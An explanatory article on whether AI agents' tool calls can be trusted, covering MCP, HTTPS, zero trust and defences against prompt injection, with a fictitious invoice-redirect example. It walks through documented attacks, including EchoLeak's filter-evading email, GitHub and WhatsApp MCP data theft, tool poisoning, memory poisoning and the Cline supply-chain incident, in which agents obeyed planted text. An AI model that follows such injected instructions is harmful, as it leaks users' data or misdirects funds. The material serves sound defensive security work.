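# Trusting AI agents' tool calls: prompt content, identity and zero-trust design

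## How an AI agent calls a tool, and what HTTPS proves

An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software, called the harness, that runs the model in a loop. The model itself only produces text. To let it send an email, query a database or move money, the harness gives it a list of tools, checks its output for requests to use them, and executes those requests. Each request, known as a tool call, is a short structured message that names a tool and supplies its arguments.

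Tool calls to other machines usually travel over HTTPS, a long-established encrypted protocol that protects messages in transit. It is harder to establish whether the decision to send a call should be trusted, because the model makes that decision after reading a single stream of text that mixes instructions from the people the agent serves with emails, web pages and documents that anybody could have written. Asking whether anything in that text can justify trusting the call combines several questions that security engineers keep separate: whether the channel is secure, who the caller is, what authority the user has delegated, whether this particular action is permitted, where the data came from, and whether the tool has been tampered with.

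Standards bodies are still working on the answers. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), invited comments until April 2026 on how an agent could prove its authority to perform a specific action, and on what controls limit the damage once planted text has misled it.

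### A payment request

In this fictitious example, Dana works in a company's accounts department. She asks the company's accounts assistant, an AI agent, to pay the approved supplier invoices that fall due this week. The assistant has three tools. `read_mail` fetches messages from the accounts mailbox, `list_approved_invoices` returns the invoices that a manager has signed off, and `send_payment` transfers money, taking an invoice number, an amount and a destination account as arguments.

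The approved list contains invoice 4417 from a supplier called Northfield Paper, for €8,200, payable to account 20443321. The assistant's standing instructions require it to check the mailbox for disputes and credit notes before it pays anything. It finds an email that appears to come from Northfield. Most of the email is a polite reminder about invoice 4417, but one sentence says that the supplier has changed banks and that this payment and all later ones should go to account 20449078. An outsider who controls that account wrote the sentence.

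### One call, step by step

Before the assistant can use a tool, the harness requests a list of tools from each tool server, the program that offers them. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema that specifies which arguments the tool accepts.

1. The harness assembles the prompt. It joins the operator's system instructions, Dana's request, the tool definitions and the results of any earlier calls into a single input. All of this text is prompt content.
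2. The model reads the prompt and writes a structured call, for instance to `list_approved_invoices`.
3. The harness picks the call out of the model's output, adds whatever credential the tool server expects, and sends the message over HTTPS.
4. The tool server runs the function and returns a result.
5. The harness appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for Dana and no further call.

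When the model writes the call to `send_payment`, its input contains Dana's request, the approved list and the planted email, so it includes two account numbers for the same supplier. Nothing in the harness described so far forces the model to use the number from the list.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, put the loop into notation that shows where the trouble enters. They describe one interaction at step *t* as a tuple

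C<sub>t</sub> = ⟨d, x<sub>t</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>⟩

where *d* is the tool's definition, *x* the arguments the agent supplies, *y* the output that comes back, and *τ* the record of everything the tool did while it ran, such as the files it changed. The agent's state then moves forward by

s<sub>t+1</sub> = F(s<sub>t</sub>, o<sub>t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>)

with *o* standing for whatever else the agent observes. The output of one call therefore helps to determine the arguments of the next. When `read_mail` returns the planted email, a stranger's words sit in *y*, and from there they can shape the *x* of `send_payment`, even though the mail server has worked exactly as it should. The client normally sees *y* and not *τ*, so it learns what the server reports about a call and has no direct view of what the server did.

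A person can review the tool call between steps 2 and 3. The Model Context Protocol's specification page *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that client software show the user the arguments before sending them. A harness can conform to the specification without following these recommendations. In the example, a confirmation window would help Dana only if she noticed that 20449078 was not the account on file.

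### What the Model Context Protocol standardizes

Without a common format, every harness would need its own connector for every mail system, ledger and payment service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces those connectors with one way of discovering and calling tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024, and it came under the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025. The US National Security Agency's security guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), treats it as the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The project's July 2026 release announcement put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

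Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines three roles. A host is the application built around the language model, a client is a connector inside the host, and a server offers tools and data. In the example, the harness is both host and client. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a plain-text format for asking another program to run a named function. MCP specifies the structure of the messages that list tools, call them, and return results or errors. It doesn't cover how the harness builds its prompt or which employee may pay which supplier. According to the protocol's own documentation, as quoted by the NSA, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

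Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* distinguishes between local and remote tool servers. A local server typically runs on the user's own machine and exchanges messages with the client through the operating system's standard input and output streams. There is no network connection, so there is no HTTPS. A remote server runs on the service provider's infrastructure and offers an HTTP endpoint. In the example, all three tools are on remote servers, and an outside payment provider operates the server for the tool that moves money.

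A request from the user's own machine can also be malicious. Some local servers accept HTTP requests, and a malicious website can try to reach them through the user's browser by DNS rebinding, which makes the site's domain name point to the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the part of the specification for HTTP connections, therefore requires a server to check the header that names the website behind a request and refuse the request if that origin is invalid.

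Written out in that format, the payment call that the outsider hopes for would look like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_payment
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_payment",
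    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "4417",
      "amount_eur": "8200.00",
      "account": "20449078"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "accounts-assistant",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, so each request now carries its own protocol version, client name and client capabilities, and any copy of the server can handle it. Two header lines repeat the method and the tool name from the body, so a gateway, which inspects traffic on its way to the server, can route or authorize the request without opening the body. A server that processes the body must reject the request if the headers and body disagree. This check catches malformed or inconsistent messages,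 but it doesn't verify that the account number is right.

The client software writes the `clientInfo` string itself, and any other program could write the same one, so the field doesn't prove which program sent the message. No field in the message records that the account number came from an email. The call Dana wanted would differ only in the last four digits of the account number.

### What the encrypted channel proves

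HTTPS is HTTP, the web's request-and-response protocol, sent over a channel protected by Transport Layer Security (TLS). Before the harness sends its first request, it and the server perform a handshake. They exchange newly generated public values and use them to compute the same secret keys, which never cross the network. The server also presents a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a domain name. The server signs the handshake with the matching private key. The harness checks the authority's signature, the domain name and the expiry date. A properly configured client closes the connection if any check fails.

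HTTPS keeps the message confidential. An eavesdropper can see that the two machines are communicating, and roughly how much, but cannot read the invoice or the token. HTTPS also protects the message's integrity in transit. If someone on the network changes one digit of the account number, the receiver detects the change with a cryptographic check and discards the message. Finally, HTTPS proves to the harness that it has reached a server holding the private key for the payment provider's domain.

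That last guarantee normally runs in one direction only. According to the standard banner on American government websites, which also heads a press release from NSA (2026), the lock icon or https:// means "you've safely connected to the .gov website". The connection confirms which site the visitor has reached, but not who the visitor is. TLS also allows the client to present a certificate, but most web services leave that option off and identify the client by a key or token sent inside the channel, like the `Authorization` line in the payment call.

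The token for an MCP server is often a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The NSA found in May 2026 that authorization in the protocol was optional and that many implementations omitted authentication. The July revision tightened several rules about how clients obtain and use credentials, but its HTTP page still says only that servers "should" implement proper authentication for all connections, while they "must" check the origin of web requests. A server can therefore accept a valid HTTPS connection without identifying the caller.

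TLS also protects a message only between the two endpoints of a connection. If a company's gateway decrypts traffic to inspect it, the gateway can read the message and could alter it before passing it on over a second connection. Model Context Protocol therefore advises server developers not to copy passwords, tokens or personal data into headers, which such intermediaries can see.

In Dana's case, the attack can succeed while all of this machinery works correctly. The mail server delivers the planted email over its own TLS connection, confidentially and unaltered. The model copies the wrong account number into the call, and TLS carries that number unchanged to the payment provider. Integrity in transit means that nobody altered the call after the harness sent it, but by then the call already contained the wrong number.

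### Authentication, authorization and prompt injection

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. When the payment provider checks the token and concludes that the call comes from the accounts assistant of Dana's company, it has authenticated the caller. (With a bearer token the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, since a thief with a copy would pass the same check.)

Authorization is the decision whether that party may do this particular thing. How much it controls depends on how narrowly the permission is defined. For example, an MCP server may vary its list of tools according to the caller's rights, and so hide `send_payment` from an assistant that shouldn't make payments. Whether an assistant may use that tool is a separate decision from whether it may pay €8,200 to account 20449078. A rule that allows the assistant to make payments, without limiting the amount or recipient,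 would let that call through.

The model carries identifiers such as invoice numbers and shopping-basket codes from one call to the next, which makes it especially easy for server designers to mistake having an identifier for having the right to use it. Knowing an invoice number, for example, doesn't authorise a caller to pay the invoice. Under Model Context Protocol guidance for authenticated servers, such a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authority over it on every call.

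Prompt injection happens when an outsider plants text in what a model reads and the model treats it as an instruction, an error the NSA describes as misreading passive content as an executable prompt. Here the text arrives in an email, but it could also be in a web page, a shared document or a tool's description. The payment provider authenticates the caller correctly, because the caller is the company's own assistant, acting with rights the company gave it. The outsider never steals the token, breaks the encryption or impersonates the assistant.

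### Zero trust

Older corporate security relied mainly on a firewall at the edge of the network to keep outsiders out. Once inside, a person or program could reach many systems with few further checks. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicized the case against relying on such a perimeter. John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the resulting approach, which does not treat the internal network as trusted.

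The standard definition of zero trust comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). It defines zero trust as a collection of concepts for making accurate access decisions on each request, with the least privilege the task needs, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A caller is not trusted just because of its position on the network or because the company owns the device, and access to one resource does not automatically bring access to another. The definition covers software as well as people, since a "subject" can be an application or other non-human entity. NIST's later practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, still builds on these principles.

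Rose and colleagues explain the older approach with an airport, where passengers pass one security checkpoint and everyone in the departure area beyond it is then trusted. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. An accounts assistant that logs in once in the morning and may then send any payment until evening has a very large implicit trust zone. Zero trust aims to shrink the zone by moving the check closer to each resource, with one component deciding on a request and another enforcing the decision.

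Authentication and authorization are separate steps in this scheme, and both come before access. Rose and colleagues list factors for the decision, including confidence in the subject's identity, the security condition of the device, and the time and location of the request. For Dana's assistant, all of these would be the same whether the account number came from the approved list or from the email. Their list also covers behavior, such as a departure from the usual pattern of use. A first payment to an unfamiliar account might trigger an alarm on that basis, but so might a supplier's honest change of bank. Booth and colleagues accordingly treat applying zero trust to agents as an open question, and they list tracking the sources of prompts and input data as a possible subject of NIST's work.

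### Six questions about one call

The payment provider can ask the first five questions below about any call it receives. The last is for whoever runs the harness to ask.

| Question | In Dana's case | What ordinary HTTPS contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the channel secure? | Could anyone read or change the call between the harness and the payment server? | A good answer, up to the point where TLS ends |
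| Who is calling? | Is it the company's assistant, or someone with a copy of its token? | Safe passage for a credential, but normally no proof of the client's identity |
| For whom? | Is the assistant acting for Dana, for a colleague, or for nobody? | Nothing |
| Is this action allowed? | May this caller pay €8,200 to account 20449078 for invoice 4417? | Nothing |
| Where did the arguments come from? | Did the account number come from the approved list or from the email? | Nothing |
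| Is the tool itself genuine? | Does `send_payment` belong to the real provider, and does it do what its description promises? | Proof of the server's domain name, but not of what its software does |

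## How text from outside becomes a tool call

The planted email reached the accounts assistant because Dana's task required the assistant to read the mailbox. Early work on prompt injection focused on users who type hostile instructions into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks by people who never use the chatbot. These attackers leave instructions where an application is likely to retrieve them while handling someone else's request. Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection.

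Its central argument, drawn from computer security, is that reading a retrieved page can amount to running a program that the page's author wrote, because the prompt mixes instructions with data.

To test the idea, Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, with instructions hidden in the code of a page open in the browser. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same kind of prompt when it read one in a page. In most cases the model kept following the planted text for the rest of the conversation. The attacker often had to supply only a goal. In one test the planted text told Bing Chat to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and Bing Chat came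 up with the small talk itself.

These demonstrations used 2023 models, and the paper gives no success rates for them. An attack on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was much less effective in larger programs. The paper's classification of threats remains more relevant than its examples, because the classification depends mainly on who can get text into the prompt.

### Where the planted text enters

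For an agent that calls tools, the routes can be sorted by the part of the prompt that carries the text.

| Route | Who can write there | Why the model reads it | What the tool server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages and mail | Anyone who can publish a page, post a comment or send an email | The task calls for a search or a look at the mailbox | A valid call from the user's own agent |
| Tool results | The server's operator, and anyone whose words the tool returns, such as the author of a bug report | The harness appends each result to the prompt | A call that reads records, then another that looks like the next step of the task |
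| Tool descriptions | The operator of any connected server | The harness loads the descriptions before the first call | The hostile server may see only a request for its tool list, while another server receives the harmful call |
| Stored memory | Whoever got text into an earlier session | The harness or a memory tool brings saved notes into later sessions | A valid call, perhaps days later, with no trace of the original document |
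| Shared files | Anyone who may edit the folder or contribute to the project | The agent opens them for background, or loads them as settings | A valid call from whichever colleague's agent opened the file |
| Messages from other agents | Whoever controls what the other agent reads | The agents share a task, or one handles mail that the other sends | A valid call under the second agent's credentials |

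The categories overlap. Dana's assistant receives mail through `read_mail`, so the planted email is also a tool result. But a tool can return hostile text even when nobody has asked for an outside document, such as in a customer's name or a support ticket's title.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists site owners, contributors and outside adversaries as possible authors of injected text on the open web. The text can be invisible to a human visitor, and Greshake and colleagues hid one instruction in an image. They also described a staged version, in which a short instruction leads the model to fetch a longer one from another address, so a filter that inspects only the original page misses the longer instruction. Users can also introduce the text themselves by copying a passage from a website and pasting it into a chat.

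The model reads tool descriptions whatever the task is, so malicious instructions placed there don't depend on being retrieved. The security company Invariant Labs named this route "tool poisoning" in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025). A poisoned description can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the whole conversation once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you".

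Stored memory lets planted text persist after the session in which it arrived. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a simple notebook and exposed it to an injection, which led the model to save part of the planted text. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes on the last conversation. It then began following the planted text again. The payload was harmless and made the assistant talk like a pirate. Newer systems are still vulnerable to this kind of attack. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026.

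Shared files work similarly in software projects, where agents read documentation, code comments and settings that many people can edit. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers also use files this way on their own machines to misuse commercial models. Their most durable way past the safeguards is now to plant a configuration file, which the agent loads and trusts in every session.

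Planted text can also spread from agent to agent. In another of Greshake and colleagues' tests, the mock assistant read a planted email, looked up the user's contacts and sent them the text, which other assistants might then read. The experiment stayed inside the mock application. A milder version could happen in Dana's company if a mail-sorting agent summarized Northfield's messages for the accounts assistant. The accounts assistant would then receive the new account number in the sorting agent's words, without the sender's address that might have raised a doubt.

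### Data theft by email, bug report and chat message

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported to Microsoft that one email from any outside sender could make Copilot disclose internal data. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. The researchers worded the email as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so it passed Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections. They also arranged it under headings on many office topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve it for an unrelated question.

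Copilot could read the employee's mailbox, files and chats. When the employee asked an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material and wrote an answer containing an image. The image's web address included the most sensitive details in Copilot's context. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, and the request delivered those details to the researchers' server without Copilot making a tool call to send them.

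Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that the changes included stripping incoming outside content of embedded images and the link format that had got past Copilot's filter. They call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, though its only known users were researchers, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

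*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrates an attack that starts with a bug report. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, anyone can normally file a report, called an issue, on a public project. The researchers set up a demonstration account with one public project and several private ones, then planted an issue on the public one. The account's owner had connected an agent, Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus, through GitHub's official MCP server, so the agent could read and change the private projects as well.

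The owner asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted one, collected information from the private projects and published it in a proposed change to the public project, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and a salary.

Every call in the sequence used the owner's legitimate access, so GitHub had no bug in its server code to fix. Invariant Labs recommended restricting an agent to one project per session and monitoring its calls, and it sells software for both. Claude Desktop asked users to confirm each call by default, but many users choose "always allow" and stop reviewing the calls.

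Confirmation can fail even when the user looks at the request. *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrated this a month earlier with an agent connected to both WhatsApp and a second server that offered a trivial fact of the day. The user approved the second server's tool while its description was harmless. At the next launch, the server replaced the description with one that included instructions on how to send WhatsApp messages. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number, although it never called the attacker's tool. The confirmation window showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting, but the stolen history was out of view to the right.

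The researchers repeated the attack without a hostile server, using only an incoming WhatsApp message, and obtained the user's contacts. This version took more work. They suspected this was because the model gave tool results less weight than tool descriptions, but they did not test it. Their only suggested fix was to be careful about connecting untrusted servers. Checks that detect a changed tool description would have helped against the hostile server but not against the incoming message.

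### Why an approved address does not stop a leak

A company can limit where its agents send data by blocking every domain that isn't on an approved list. Microsoft had such a list for Copilot's images. The researchers got around it with an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any other web address given to it. The browser contacted Microsoft over a valid encrypted connection, and the Teams service then passed the stolen details to the outside server.

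The check against the list compares domain names, and the TLS certificate confirms that the connection has reached the named domain. Neither identifies the customer account that will receive the data. Large online services host many customers under one domain, and the account is specified in the request's path, body or credential. For example, WhatsApp's servers are the correct destination whether a message is for Dana's colleague or a thief. In the GitHub case, the data moved from private projects to a public one without leaving GitHub.

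An approved service may also send data onward as part of its normal work. Slack, for example, fetches pages linked in messages so that it can display previews. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows how this can leak data even when an agent can post only to a private channel. Planted text can lead the agent to write private data into a link to an outside server, and Slack then sends the data to that server when it fetches the page for the preview.

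A service with no internet access can still carry data between accounts that share it. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a case that Check Point Research found in ChatGPT. The assistant runs code in a container, a sealed-off workspace that cannot contact another customer's container. But every container could reach the same internal store of software packages, and any container could read notes that another had attached to items there. In the demonstration, a planted prompt led the victim's ChatGPT to collect mail from a connected Gmail account and leave it in the store for the attacker's session, while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since closed this path.

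Dana's payment has the same weakness, because a rule that lets the assistant contact only the payment provider's domain would allow the call with either account number. A useful rule has to check the recipient inside the message against some record of legitimate recipients.

### A bug report and a software release

The best-documented case of 2026 ended with an unauthorized release of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool whose makers claimed five million installations. In December 2025 they added an AI agent that read each new issue on their GitHub project and prepared a response. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the automation pasted its title directly into the agent's prompt. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) explains how an attacker could exploit this.

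The agent could run commands on the machine that processed the issue. A planted title could lead it to install a software package the attacker had chosen, and the package would run its own code during installation, before the model could inspect it. Khan tried this on a copy of the project, and the model, Claude Opus 4.5, installed the package every time.

The agent's GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the only secret it could reach directly was the model's API key. But the job that ran the agent shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. The attacker's code could flood the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly job would load the altered files and expose its publishing credentials, which also worked for the main product.

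Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and received no substantive reply. He published his account on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an unknown party used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that the release installed OpenClaw, a separate, non-malicious AI agent, and changed nothing else of substance.

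The release remained the current version for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity put the downloads at roughly 4,000. The Hacker News (2026) quoted a researcher at Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low. Cline then revoked the correct token and changed its publishing process to support OpenID Connect, which lets the build system prove its identity without a stored password.

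The token theft and the unauthorized release are established facts. It's less certain how the intruder obtained the token, but prompt injection was probably the first step. Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found. Khan is more cautious, calling the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in. He saw signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, before he published anything.

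### The conditions for serious harm

The software developer Simon Willison calls a combination of three capabilities the "lethal trifecta". His comment on *GitHub MCP Exploited* lists them as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three because it could access private projects, read public issues, and publish a change. Willison's 2025 note on EchoLeak identifies the same combination in Copilot, where information could be sent out through an image address. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the attack. For example, if Copilot had never retrieved mail from outside the company, the planted email would have had no effect.

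The trifecta describes data theft, but Dana's problem is that the outsider could get the assistant to pay the wrong account. He doesn't need to learn anything from the company's files to do that.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on Willison's idea, covers this case because it defines the capabilities more broadly. The three capabilities are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Meta advises that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these in one session. If the task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should approve the agent's actions. Dana's assistant reads outside mail, can use a payment system, and moves money, so under this rule it shouldn't pay invoices unsupervised.

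Counting an agent's capabilities requires knowing what it can reach. Cline's agent had access to sensitive systems through a shared cache, but someone who judged it by its restricted GitHub token might have concluded that it had only the other two capabilities and passed the test. An agent with only two capabilities can still do damage. For example, an assistant that reads public comments and edits a public web page has no secrets to leak, but a planted comment could lead it to deface the page.

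Memory can weaken a limit that applies to each session separately. Suppose the accounts assistant reads mail in the morning without access to payments, saves a note that Northfield has changed banks, and makes payments in the afternoon without access to mail. If the assistant treats its own notes as trustworthy, each session has only two of the capabilities, but the outsider's account number still passes from the first to the second. Separating the sessions helps only if the assistant treats the morning's notes as untrusted input in the afternoon.

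### How common the attacks are

In April 2026 Google published a study that searched the public web for planted instructions. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages every month. They first searched for familiar phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Google's Gemini model to check whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were needed to filter out articles and research papers about prompt injection, which made up most of the initial matches.

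Much of the remaining text was harmless or self-serving. Some site owners played pranks on AI assistants, some tried to improve the summaries readers would get, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay away from the site. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete files, mostly crude and apparently experimental. Detections of malicious text rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the number of pages behind that increase.

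The search missed private mail and most social media. It also relied on recognizable phrases. The EchoLeak email read like a message to an employee, and Northfield's supposed change of bank looks like an ordinary business notice, so neither would have matched the phrases Google gave as examples.

Check Point Research's detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. The company treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because text that arrives in documents or through agents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat. That inference is reasonable, but Check Point's promotional page, *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, states in a headline that indirect injections themselves rose fivefold.

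Both figures count attempts, not how often a model obeys such text. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks, so attempts will probably increase. Successes are much harder to count. Of the four cases detailed here, three were demonstrations by researchers, and the fourth involved an actual intruder whose first step is probable but not confirmed. A successful attack may also leave little evidence with the service it targets. The payment provider's log would show that Dana's company paid €8,200 through its own assistant, using a valid token, while the email that supplied the account number would still be in the company's mailbox.

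## Whether prompt content can prove that a call is authorized

A valid connection and a valid token don't tell the payment provider whether Dana wanted the payment to account 20449078. The missing proof might seem to lie in the text that the model read, which includes Dana's request and the operator's instructions, and could include some mark that only authorized people know how to make. Four premises together rule this out:

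1. Proof of authority must be something that an unauthorized party cannot produce.
2. Outsiders can write text that enters the prompt.
3. The model has no reliable, enforced boundary between instructions and data.
4. The tool server receives only the resulting call.

Prompt content cannot prove that a call is authorized, because outsiders can write into the prompt and the model may act on what they write. An outsider's text can therefore lead to the same call as a genuine request. The tool server receives only the call, which cannot be used to distinguish the two.

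Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, reaches the same conclusion and turns it into a test. If only the natural-language text around a request changes and the recorded permissions stay fixed, the authorization decision should stay the same. In Liu's design, a call needs an active grant that matches the caller, the type of action and the resource affected. The design can also require a person's approval, but that approval cannot replace a missing grant.

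For some agents, one of the premises is false. If the assistant read only Dana's typed requests and the approved invoice list, no outsider could write into its prompt. But the protection would then come from the restrictions on who can write to those two sources, whatever the text said. A company could also send the whole prompt to the payment provider along with the call. The provider would then have to work out which parts of a long text carried authority, and if it used a language model for that, it would face the same problem as the assistant. It would also receive the company's private mail.

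The argument applies only to granting permission. Prompt content can still justify refusing or delaying a call. For example, two different account numbers for one supplier are a good reason to stop and ask Dana. An outsider could exploit this caution to delay a payment, but that usually does less harm than redirecting it.

### A secret phrase

Suppose the assistant's instructions say to make payments only when the request contains the phrase "copper lantern", which the operator has given to Dana and her colleagues. An outsider is unlikely to guess the phrase but doesn't need to, because Dana includes it in her request. The condition is therefore already met when the assistant opens the planted email, and the phrase doesn't specify which account to pay.

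The phrase is also easy to leak. It is in the prompt as plain text, and an attacker can plant an instruction telling the model to repeat it in a reply or a web search. The payment provider never receives the phrase. If the harness copied it into each call for the provider to check, it would become a bearer token stored where the model could reveal it.

In *Signed-Prompt*, Suo (2024) proposed a more elaborate version of this idea. Despite the name, the method uses a secret vocabulary and no cryptographic signature. An encoder replaces any expression in the user's request that means "delete" with an invented word, "toeowx". A second model is adapted to output the real deletion command for "toeowx" and an error command for "delete" or "erase". An email that tells the assistant to delete everything should then produce only an error, as long as its author doesn't know the invented word.

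None of the attacks in Suo's experiment caused a deletion. But the experiment tested only one command, and the attacks were ordinary deletion requests in various languages and phrasings; none was an attempt to extract the invented word. One of the two models also failed on about 27% of genuine signed commands in the multilingual group.

Even a well-kept secret word for "pay" would not protect Dana, because the planted email only has to supply an account number for a payment she has already ordered. If she pasted Northfield's email into her request, the encoder could sign the supplier's supposed instructions along with hers.

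### A rule in the system prompt

The operator could instead add a rule to the system instructions, such as "only pay listed suppliers". Northfield is a listed supplier, so the fraudulent payment complies with this rule. A tighter rule, to pay only the account shown on the approved list, would make the payment correct whenever the model follows it. However, the model decides each time how to apply the rule. A fraudster can claim by email that the list is out of date or that the finance director has approved an exception, and the model has only text to judge the claim by.

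*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) examines a similar conflict. An agent that manages files has a tool for deleting all of them. Its memory contains a genuine record telling it to preserve the files, and then a conflicting record arrives with invented priority markings. Across 50 prompts and 29 model endpoints, models called the delete tool 1.21% of the time on average under the rule the researchers fixed before collecting data, while a different rule gave 12.9%. The failures appeared under permissive system prompts, such as one telling the agent to follow the most authoritative instructions, and largely disappeared under restrictive ones.

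Careful wording therefore helps considerably, but a later edit to the system prompt for an unrelated purpose could weaken the protection without anyone noticing. Specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, advise companies not to treat such wording as a control at all. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes their guidance: "The model is never the control". The specialists recommend a policy engine outside the model that evaluates each tool call and denies it by default.

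The rule about accounts becomes that kind of control when ordinary software compares the account in the call with a stored record. The software doesn't read the email, so nothing in the email can change the comparison.

### A signed request

A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly that message, since changing a single character makes the check fail. Suppose Dana's computer signs her request to pay the approved invoices, and the harness verifies the signature before it runs the model. An outsider can no longer pose as Dana by typing his own request.

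The assistant then reads the mailbox and copies the wrong account number into a payment call. Dana's signature is still valid because nobody has altered her request. The signature proves where the request came from, but it doesn't prove that the call follows from the request, which didn't include an account number.

*A2AS* (2025) proposes a security framework for agents, and its own example shows how an authenticated prompt can still expose a model to untrusted text. The framework computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from a prompt's content and details such as its origin, and places the hash beside the text in the model's input. Software can then reject a prompt whose hash doesn't match. In the example, the authenticated prompt asks an assistant to review all the user's emails for a weekly report. The instruction is genuine, but following it requires the model to read messages that anyone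 could have written.

Later work tries to connect the signature to what the agent does next. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) signs the original request and every prompt that the agent derives from it, keeping a record of the chain. Each derived prompt can have only the permissions that its parent, the tool and the organization all allow:

P′.policy = P.policy ∩ Tool.policy ∩ Org.policy

This stops an agent from gaining new powers as it works. In Dana's case, though, all three policies would allow `send_payment`, and a payment to the wrong account would pass unless one of them restricted recipients. The proposal also suggests using a model to score how far a derived prompt has drifted from the original intent, but that model would have to interpret text that an outsider may have influenced.

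*Encrypted Prompt*, another proposal, attaches the user's current permissions to each request in encrypted form. As *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes it, the server checks those permissions before it carries out any call the model proposes. Because the server does the checking, the protection doesn't depend on the model understanding or obeying the attached permissions.

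The company that runs the model could also sign the call. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines such a signature as showing which model issued the call, with what tool and arguments, and that nobody has tampered with it. This would help to investigate a fraud but not prevent one, since the model did issue the call to account 20449078. Liu similarly notes that a valid cryptographic check on an approval message doesn't show that a person reviewed or intended the action.

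A signature can stop the fraud if it covers the exact action. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026) describes a design in which an authorized party signs a sequence of permitted steps in advance, and software outside the model compares each proposed call with the signed step and its arguments. An injection may still redirect the model's reasoning, but a call that departs from the signed sequence fails. However, somebody must know the steps and arguments beforehand, and the signature would authorize the fraud if that person had taken Northfield's account number from the planted email.

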